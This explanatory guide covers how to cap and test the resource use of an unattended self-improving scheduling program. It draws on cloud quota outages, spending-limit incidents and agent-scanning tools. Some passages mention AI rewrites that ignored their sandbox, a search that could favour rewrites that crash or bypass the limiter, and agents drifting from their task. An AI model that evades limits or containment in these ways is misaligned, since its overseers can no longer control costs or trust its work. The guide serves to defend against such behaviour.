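In the repaired version, when a request is cancelled, the service waits for the sandbox to be created, then deletes it or keeps it for another request. If an error leaves it unclear whether a sandbox exists, the service looks it up by name and deletes it only if its identifier matches the original request. This check matters because a simpler repair, which deleted the named sandbox after any error, removed someone else's sandbox in all 40 trials of a name conflict. The service also repeats each delete command until it can confirm the result.

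The final version left no sandbox without an owner in 1,000 trials with a simulated Kubernetes or in 25 trials on a real cluster. The simulation did not cover everything that can go wrong on a busy cluster. Sandman also doesn't search regularly for ownerless sandboxes, so it could miss leaks that its designers didn't think of.

An expiry time limits even those leaks. When Yan and colleagues cancelled 215 requests to a rival system, OpenSandbox, 191 sandboxes kept running. But the researchers had raised the sandbox lifetime from OpenSandbox's default of ten minutes to four hours, and had spent more effort tuning their own system. The scheduling program's jobs already have expiry times, because the gateway refuses any job without a time limit, so an orphaned job can use no more than the gateway reserved for it.

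Processes can also be orphaned. Sandman's early versions sometimes left child processes behind after a command timed out. Killing the whole process group left none behind in seven of eight test scenarios, but one kind of child process survived. Killing a Linux control group would kill that kind of process too.

Sandman has another leak that Yan and colleagues have not fixed. Its optional pool caps the number of live sandboxes, but when the pool returns an error, a worker creates a sandbox directly, outside the cap, even if the error means that the pool is full. In one experiment, 4.3% of the tests that graded agents' work ran in sandboxes created this way. A worker needs to be able to tell a full pool from a faulty one, and it should not bypass the cap in either case.

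### Two outages that began in quota systems

A limiter can also do harm by stopping work that should continue. On 14 December 2020, people around the world could not log in to Gmail, YouTube or Google's cloud services. The cause was an automated system that sets storage quotas for Google's own services.

SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) quotes Google's incident report. In October, Google had begun moving its User ID Service, which handles login credentials, to a new quota system. Parts of the old system left in place wrongly reported the service's usage as zero. When a grace period ended about two months later, the quota system reduced the account database's allowance, and the database could no longer store updates. Its data soon went out of date, and the User ID Service rejects login requests when it detects outdated data.

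Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover a service with a reported load of zero. According to IT World Canada, engineers first disabled the quota system in one data centre, saw an improvement, and disabled it everywhere five minutes later. Most services recovered within another six minutes. The outage lasted 47 minutes. Many of Google's internal tools also failed, according to the company's preliminary statement, reproduced in IsDown's *Google Cloud Infrastructure Components Incident #20013* (2020).

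The same error would have the opposite effect on the scheduling program. If its meter reported zero, the gateway would count all 2,000 GPU-hours as unused, however long the program ran. The gateway should therefore treat an implausible reading as a missing one. If Slurm shows eight busy GPUs and the gateway's record shows no use, at least one record is wrong, and the gateway should refuse new jobs until someone finds out which.

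The June 2025 outage began in Service Control, the software that checks whether the customer behind each request to Google's cloud services has permission and enough quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces the full incident report.

On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to Service Control. The faulty part of the code did not run during the gradual rollout because no policy yet required it. On 12 June, Google's systems copied a new policy with blank fields around the world within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blanks, so it crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region. A preliminary report from Google (2025) attributes the bad policy to an automated quota update.

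Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had a switch for turning off the new check, but it took about 40 minutes from the start of the incident to apply it everywhere. In the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control then restarted at once that they overloaded the database holding the quota policies. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google had not made the copies wait a random, increasing time before each retry, which would have spread out the load. The scheduling program's workers need to wait in this way too, or 50 of them could overload a gateway that has just restarted.

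The outage also took down the page where Google reports outages, so the first public notice came about an hour late. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it at the same time. The scheduling program's owner should be able to see and cancel jobs in Slurm without going through the gateway.

IT World Canada reports that after the 2020 outage, Google planned to review its quota automation to prevent fast global changes. In the second outage, less than five years later, a quota change reached every region within seconds. The two outages involved different systems, so Google may have carried out its plan for the first system. Still, a change to a limit can do as much damage as a change to code, so it should be rolled out just as gradually.

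### Failing open or closed

A limiter *fails open* if work continues unchecked when the limiter breaks, and *fails closed* if work stops. Google's engineers ended both outages by bypassing the quota system, and after the second the company promised to make Service Control fail open. Failing open is usually right for a service that people depend on, because a few hours without quota checks might let some customers use more than their share, whereas refusing every request stops all of them from working.

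This reasoning applies to quotas but much less to permissions. The User ID Service refuses logins "for security reasons" when its data is outdated, since wrongly accepting one could let someone into another person's account. Service Control checks both permissions and quotas, so its designers need to decide separately for each.

Wrongly refusing the scheduling program's requests does little harm. If the limiter is broken for three hours and fails closed, a search on eight GPUs falls 24 GPU-hours behind, and nobody outside the project notices. If it fails open, the program can use all 64 GPUs for those three hours, a total of 192 GPU-hours costing $384. Over a 64-hour weekend, it could use 4,096 GPU-hours and cost $8,192, well above the tolerable loss of $5,000. Model calls would add to the cost.

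Failing open also creates a bad incentive in a program that selects its own rewrites. Suppose one rewrite sends so many requests that the gateway crashes. If the crash removes the limit, that rewrite can run more tests than its competitors and will probably find a better scheduler, so the search keeps it. If the gateway fails closed instead, all work stops and the search discards the rewrite because it produced no results.

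Failing closed throws away running jobs whenever the gateway has a brief fault. The owner can avoid this by letting the system continue with its last valid settings, a middle course that Google calls "fail static". Google (2020) describes a network built this way, which ran normally for several minutes after its control software failed. It then withdrew its routes, and part of one London-area data-centre region was unreachable for 1 hour and 24 minutes. Google concluded that the network should cope better with longer failures.

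For the scheduling program, failing static means that running jobs may finish but no new job may start. This is safe because the gateway reserved the running jobs' maximum use beforehand and Slurm enforces their time limits. Similarly, virtual machines already running on Google's cloud kept working in June 2025.

The cluster may already be using a scheduler that the program discovered. Other people's jobs depend on it, so it must keep running when the search stops, whether the gateway has broken or the budget has run out. The owner should install the approved scheduler as a separate program that can run without the gateway or the search.

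### Who can raise a limit

Limits sometimes turn out to be too low, and an owner with no procedure for raising them will probably do it in a hurry, when the program has stopped and a deadline is near. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* describes what can happen when the wrong person can raise a limit. Within hours, a developer at the security company OX Security used up the firm's monthly budget for Cursor, a programming tool that charges for its use of language models. After a notice that he had passed the limit, he found that he could raise it to over $1 million, although he was not an administrator. The administrator received no notification.

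According to Cursor's documentation, administrators could increase the limit, which most readers would take to mean that only administrators could. OX Security also demonstrated that an attacker could use an ordinary member's account to raise the limit and run up charges. OX sells security products and has an interest in alarming findings, but the original incident affected its own budget. ITPro reported that Cursor's spending controls were off by default and that bills appeared hours or days later.

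A limit can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Mint reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent $1,000 in a weekend of programming with Claude. His account bought another $1,000 of credit whenever the balance ran low, without further approval. Jenkins attributed some of the spending to agents that made mistakes or drifted from the task. He had no limit, though many of his employees did and needed permission to exceed theirs.

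The $1,000 did little harm because the chief executive was checking his phone. An unattended program would have kept going. The slow loop of model calls described earlier costs $4,320 in 30 days. If the scheduling program's account started with $500 and refilled itself in the same way, the loop would need four refills in that time.

The program may request a higher limit, but it should not be able to grant one. Its owner can approve an increase that stays within the tolerable loss. Whoever would have to pay should decide on anything larger, and the cluster's administrator needs a say if other users would wait longer. Everyone with a stake in the limit should receive notice of any change, including the person who made it, because an unexpected notice may be the first sign of a stolen account.

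A request to raise a limit should explain why the original amount was not enough. The evidence must come from gateway and Slurm records, because the program's own account could be wrong.

| Explanation | What the records show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Workers keep crashing | Many short jobs without a score | Fix the fault and keep the limit |
| Each test has become larger | The usual number of tests, with more GPU-hours each | Size the budget again |
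| The search is still improving | Rising scores on independent tests | Consider an increase |
| Someone else is using the account | Jobs that the gateway never submitted | Stop everything and investigate |

Each increase should be small and have an end date. Percentages can mislead because they compound, so three successive increases of 50% turn 2,000 GPU-hours into 6,750. Raising the limit by a fixed amount, and capping the number of increases per run, prevents this. The pool for recovering from failures is not a substitute for an increase, since it exists to repair interrupted work.

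### A request for 3,000 GPU-hours

Suppose the program is close to its limit of 2,000 GPU-hours and the request is for 3,000. The owner based the original limit on past runs plus a margin, so a run that comes this close to it is already unusual.

The average result per unit spent is misleading when most of the gains came early. On the logarithmic curve, 2,000 GPU-hours have produced 76.0 points. At $200 a point, that is $7.60 of value for each GPU-hour, which costs $2. But the last 500 GPU-hours added only 2.9 points, worth $575, and cost $1,000. The next 1,000 would add 4.1 points, worth about $810, for $2,000, so on these figures the owner should refuse to fund them.

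If the last 500 GPU-hours had added 8 points, they would have produced $1,600 of value for $1,000, which could justify raising the limit. The scores should come from replays of days the program has not used in its search, because testing many schedulers on the same few days will turn up some that work well only on those days.

Even then, the full request is too large, because its cost of $6,000, plus the $500 for model calls, exceeds the tolerable loss of $5,000. The first $4,000 counts towards that limit even though it is already spent, because the tolerable loss is the most the owner can afford to lose on the whole run. Only the extra $2,000 counts when judging whether more search is worth its price.

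The highest limit that fits is

$$\frac{5{,}000 - 500}{2} = 2{,}250 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

so the owner can approve 250 more. If the recent rate continued, these would add 4 points, worth $800, for $500. A larger increase would require whoever pays to accept a possible loss of $6,500 first.

The request also conflicts with the run's 14-day limit. On eight GPUs, 3,000 GPU-hours take 375 hours, or 15.6 days. Approving the full amount would mean extending the deadline or allowing more GPUs at once, and either change would affect other users. The extra 250 GPU-hours take about 31 hours, so they fit if the program reached its limit with at least a day and a half left.

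Both counters need the new value, which is 2,250 GPU-hours in the gateway and 135,000 GPU-minutes in Slurm. If the owner changes only the gateway, Slurm will still stop the program at 2,000 GPU-hours. The increase could expire after three days, which allows for some waiting in the queue. Both limits then return to 2,000 GPU-hours, and because the program has already used more than that, it can't start anything else.

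A warning at 80% of the original limit leaves time to decide. With 400 GPU-hours remaining, a program on eight GPUs has 50 hours before it reaches the limit. If nobody has answered by then, the program saves its state and stops, and it can resume from that state if the owner approves the request later.

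## Testing that a limit holds

Before the scheduling program runs unattended, its owner should try to exceed every limit. Doing this with the real limits would cost at least $4,500, so the test uses a trial account with much lower limits.

A short script makes the requests instead of the scheduling program, because the program might not come near a limit during the test. The script runs in the program's container and under its account, so it has the same permissions. It stops by itself at twice each trial limit, so a failed test does little harm.

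### Exceeding each limit

| Resource | Trial limit | What the script does | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2 | Uses one GPU for 90 minutes, then asks for another hour | The gateway refuses the second job | The job appears in Slurm's queue |
| GPUs at once | 8 | Asks for a ninth while eight are busy | The gateway refuses | Slurm shows nine busy GPUs |
| Memory | 1 GB | Fills memory steadily | The kernel kills the job at about 1 GB | The script reaches 2 GB |
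| Processes at once | 10 | Starts processes that only wait | The kernel refuses to go above 10 | 20 processes are waiting |
| Processes started | 20 | Starts short processes one after another | A program outside the container stops it at 20 | The script reaches 40 |
| Storage | 1 GB | Writes a growing file, then a small final save | The file stops short of 1 GB and the save succeeds | The file reaches 2 GB, or the save fails |
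| Network traffic | 10 MB, to the gateway only | Sends 20 MB to the gateway, then contacts a test server | Traffic stops at 10 MB and the server receives nothing | The server's log shows a connection |
| Model tokens | 50,000 | Requests a call that could use 60,000 | The gateway refuses before contacting the provider | The provider's records show the call |
| Money | $1 | Switches to a more expensive model and keeps calling | The gateway refuses any call that could exceed the balance | The provider charges more than $1 |
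| Elapsed time | 10 minutes | Ignores the request to stop | Slurm kills the job soon afterwards | The job is still running after 20 minutes |
| Copies | 1 | Starts a second copy | The gateway refuses its requests | Both copies receive work |

The owner resets the trial account between tests so that one test doesn't use up another's budget.

The script should also make requests that fit within the limits, since a gateway that refused everything would pass most of these tests. After the 90-minute job, for example, the gateway should accept a request for another 30 minutes on one GPU.

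When two limits cover the same resource, the owner has to test each separately. If the gateway and Slurm both allow 2 GPU-hours, the gateway refuses the extra job before it reaches Slurm, so Slurm's limit goes untested. To check whether Slurm would stop the job, the owner can raise only the gateway's limit to 10 GPU-hours and repeat the test.

The owner can then restore the real limits and check the GPU-hour limit without using any GPU time. A job on eight GPUs for 251 hours could use 2,008 GPU-hours, so the gateway should refuse it and give the GPU-hour limit as the reason. It should accept a 200-hour job, which the owner cancels before it starts.

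### Workers, new names and a missing ledger

The remaining steps test the limiter itself.

| Step | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Start two workers that each ask for 90 minutes on one GPU, with 2 GPU-hours between them | One starts and the gateway refuses the other | Both start |
| Use up the budget, then restart the program under a new name in a new container | The balance is still zero | The program has a fresh 2 GPU-hours |
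| Submit a change to the limit settings from the program's account | The system refuses and logs the attempt | The settings change, or the log shows nothing |
| Turn off the ledger service | New work stops, while running jobs may finish | A new job starts |
| Compare the meter with the provider's bill | Both show the same calls and tokens | The bill includes calls that the ledger lacks |

The two workers should send their requests at the same moment, and the owner should repeat the test many times. If a timing fault lets both jobs start in 5% of attempts, the probability of missing it in $n$ independent attempts is

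$$(1 - 0.05)^n$$

which is 95% for one attempt and falls below 5% only after 59. The owner can cancel the jobs as soon as the gateway answers, so the repeats cost almost nothing.

After the settings test, the owner should log in separately and read the settings, because an error message doesn't prove that they are unchanged. The script should also try to delete an entry from the usage record, read the provider's key and use a GPU directly. *Bounded Autonomy* depends on a ledger that the agent can't alter. Chen and colleagues assume this, and the deletion attempt tests it.

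The owner should test the gateway with a slow ledger as well as with the ledger turned off. A gateway that passes the test with the ledger off will still fail on a busy day if it waits ten seconds for an answer and then lets the request through. When the ledger comes back, its balance should include any jobs that finished in the meantime.

The comparison with the provider's bill has to wait until the billing figures are complete, which may take a day. Counts of calls and tokens are more useful than dollar totals because a small discrepancy in dollars looks like rounding. The 15 unmetered requests in RSIGym cost about $0.06, or 0.012% of the $500 budget. They would stand out in a count of calls, but only if the count came from the bill for the account that paid for them.

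### An inventory of what the program can reach

The acceptance test covers only resources the owner has thought of. To find others, the owner lists every credential, service and machine the program can reach and names the meter for each.

Part of the list comes from inside the container, where a script under the program's account can record the files it can read, the disks it can write to and the addresses that answer it. The rest comes from the administrators of the cluster and the cloud accounts, who can look up what the program's credentials allow. An inventory for the scheduling program might begin like this:

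| What the program can reach | What it could use | Meter | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | GPUs, model calls | Ledger, Slurm and the provider's bill | Keep it |
| Shared disk | Storage, disk reads | A quota for storage, none for reads | Limit reads per hour |
| System log | Storage outside the program's quota | None | Cap the log's size |
| Cluster login machine | Processor time | None | Remove access |
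| Old key for another model provider | Money | Only that provider's bill | Cancel the key |
| Queue for human review | Administrators' time | None | Allow five schedulers a week |

Anything without a meter needs one, or the program should lose access to it. The owner can look for gaps by closing the gateway and letting the test script try everything on the list for an hour. Any use that appears elsewhere during that hour bypassed the gateway.

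Logs are easy to forget because the program may not write them itself. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (USENIX Security 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues examined what five well-known AI agents keep after a conversation. They found that 62% of the places where an agent stored data and never deleted it were for the developers' own purposes, such as logs. Most of the rest belonged to tools that downloaded files. The inventory should therefore also record when the system deletes each kind of data.

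### Finding overruns before deployment

Checking a program's code can reveal some faults before it runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool for finding endless loops in AI agents. It translates code from any of eight agent frameworks into a common form and maps how model calls, tools and retries lead to one another. It then picks out cycles that could repeat a resource-heavy step or keep adding to stored data, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A language model removes candidates that look harmless.

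A sample assistant published by NVIDIA contained a loop with no limit on the number of repeats. If the language model returned an empty reply, the program added a message asking for a real answer and called the model again, with a longer history each time.

IAL-Scan reported 74 such loops in 6,549 open-source projects. Researchers read the code and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The other six reports, about 8%, were false alarms because the loops had an effective limit in a place the tool had missed, such as a framework's default settings. Unlimited retries were the most common fault, with 17 cases.

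The number of loops IAL-Scan missed is much less certain. Hou and colleagues found seven by checking what two other methods had reported. They ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had candidates, and did not look for missed loops in the other 6,285.

The filtering step's results also vary from run to run. Three runs found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops, although the code analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time. Those candidates average about 1.3 per project, so an owner with one program to check could skip the filter and read all of that program's candidates.

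IAL-Scan assumes that an agent's code doesn't change after deployment, and Hou and colleagues say it handles custom schedulers poorly. Both are problems for the scheduling program. At about 31 seconds per check, the owner could scan 1,000 rewrites in under nine hours. But the tool would probably report the main search loop every time, because the limit on that loop is in the gateway, not in the code it scans.

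*Autonomy Comes with Costs* presents a second tool, AgentDoS, which runs the agent on automatically generated test inputs, a method called *fuzzing*, instead of only reading its code. It first finds places in the code where a user's request could make the agent fill memory or disk space. A language model then writes requests meant to reach each place, and AgentDoS scores them by how close they come to it and how much memory or disk space they use. It keeps altering the best requests until the agent stops responding or time runs out.

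AgentDoS found 36 faults in 16 of the 20 open-source agents that Luo and colleagues tested, with no false alarms. In one agent, limits applied to each chat session, but downloaded files stayed on the disk after the session ended. Each new session therefore started with fresh limits but less free disk space. Restarting the scheduling program under a new name should reveal this kind of fault. The developers of AutoGPT, another of the agents, responded to a similar fault by limiting each download to 100 MB and each working directory to 1 GB, and they now delete the directory after each task.

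Luo and colleagues report that AgentDoS found 36 of 38 known faults, or 94.7%. This is probably much too high an estimate of the share it finds overall. The two missed faults came from a random sample of 103 places, about 5% of those AgentDoS had not flagged. If the other 95% were similar, it missed about 40 faults in total, slightly more than it found. Because the sample contained only two, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 5 to 140.

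Luo and colleagues say that two more places in the sample could in principle exhaust an agent's resources, but too slowly to matter in practice. One would have taken more than 24 hours, whereas AgentDoS tests each place for at most 20 minutes. But a program that runs unattended for 14 days leaves time for such slow growth, so its owner should also measure how fast memory and disk use grow in a supervised run. If the scheduling program leaves behind 2 GB an hour, it will fill its 500 GB in a little over ten days.

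Testing one agent took about six hours of processor time and $44 in model calls, which is little enough to be practical for the scheduling program. But AgentDoS covers only memory and disk space, so the tests of GPU-hours and money are still needed.

In Forcepoint's simulation, an agent made 500 tool calls without limits and one with them. This was a vendor's demonstration with an arbitrary ceiling, so it is weak evidence of how large a real overrun would be. MITRE, a non-profit, describes the same pattern of needless queries and tool calls in *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

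The simulation is still a good model for an acceptance test. The scheduling program's owner could replace the outside language model with a stand-in that always recommends ten more tests, and check that the program stops at its limit. The owner could then run the program with ordinary replies and check that it finishes its work.

### Signs that call for a stop

Once the program is running, some signs justify stopping it before anyone knows the cause. The clearest is usage missing from the ledger, such as a busy GPU with no matching job or a charge with no matching call. The limiter can't stop usage it doesn't count, so the loss could keep growing. The cause may be a late report, but a short pause does little harm.

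Repeated calls without progress are harder to recognise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a maximum number of steps, such as 25, and three ways to detect a loop earlier:

- an action and its result exactly match a recent pair
- consecutive actions have a similarity score above 0.95
- a measure of progress hasn't improved for a set number of steps

The similarity score would cause many false alarms for the scheduling program, whose requests for rewrites are all much alike. A lack of improvement is also normal in a long search. In a blind search, the probability that none of the next $k$ candidates beats the best of the first $n$ is

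$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

so after 1,000 tests there is a 91% chance that the next 100 bring no improvement.

Exact repeats are a better sign because testing the same code on the same data again usually adds no information. The comparison should ignore details such as the time of the request, which would make every call look new. The gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* converts calls to a standard form before comparing them, and checks whether anything in the application has changed. The scheduling program's owner might stop it after 20 identical tests or 20 crashes in a row.

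An edit near timeout or quota code should stop the program until someone has read the edit. It can't change a limit that the gateway enforces, but it may show that tests are running out of time or that the search has begun to favour versions that ignore limits. Searching the edits for words like "timeout" would flag far too many, because the program is meant to rewrite scheduling code, which is full of such terms. The owner should instead mark the few files that control the program's own tests and stop the program only for edits to those.

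Someone also has to monitor the program. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, includes alerts for unusual spending and runaway loops among its controls for AI systems. But a Forcepoint researcher told SC Media that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work, so each may assume the other would notice. The owner should name one person who receives the alerts and can stop the program, or let separate software stop it immediately, because 64 GPUs left running for ten hours overnight cost $1,280.

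### Testing again after a change

A pass shows that the known limits held against the script's requests, given the program's code and access that day. Zelikman and colleagues found that about one in 240 of GPT-4's rewrites ignored the sandbox, so testing only the first version would almost certainly miss such behaviour. A later version might also start more threads, write larger files or depend on a service missing from the inventory.

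Repeating the full test after every rewrite would take too long and is mostly unnecessary, because most of the steps test the gateway, Slurm and the permissions, which a rewrite can't change if the earlier tests were right. The owner should repeat those steps when someone changes the limiter, the program's account or the machines it can reach. For each rewrite that the search keeps, a shorter test can run the new version under small limits, compare its resource use with the ledger and check for new connections. If this takes five minutes and the search keeps 30 rewrites, the tests add two and a half hours to a 14-day run.

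Software outside the program's reach should run this test and keep the previous version in place until the new one passes. The program's access can also change even if its code doesn't, for example when a colleague leaves a file containing a password on the shared disk. So the owner should rebuild the inventory every night and hold back new jobs if the inventory lists anything without a meter.
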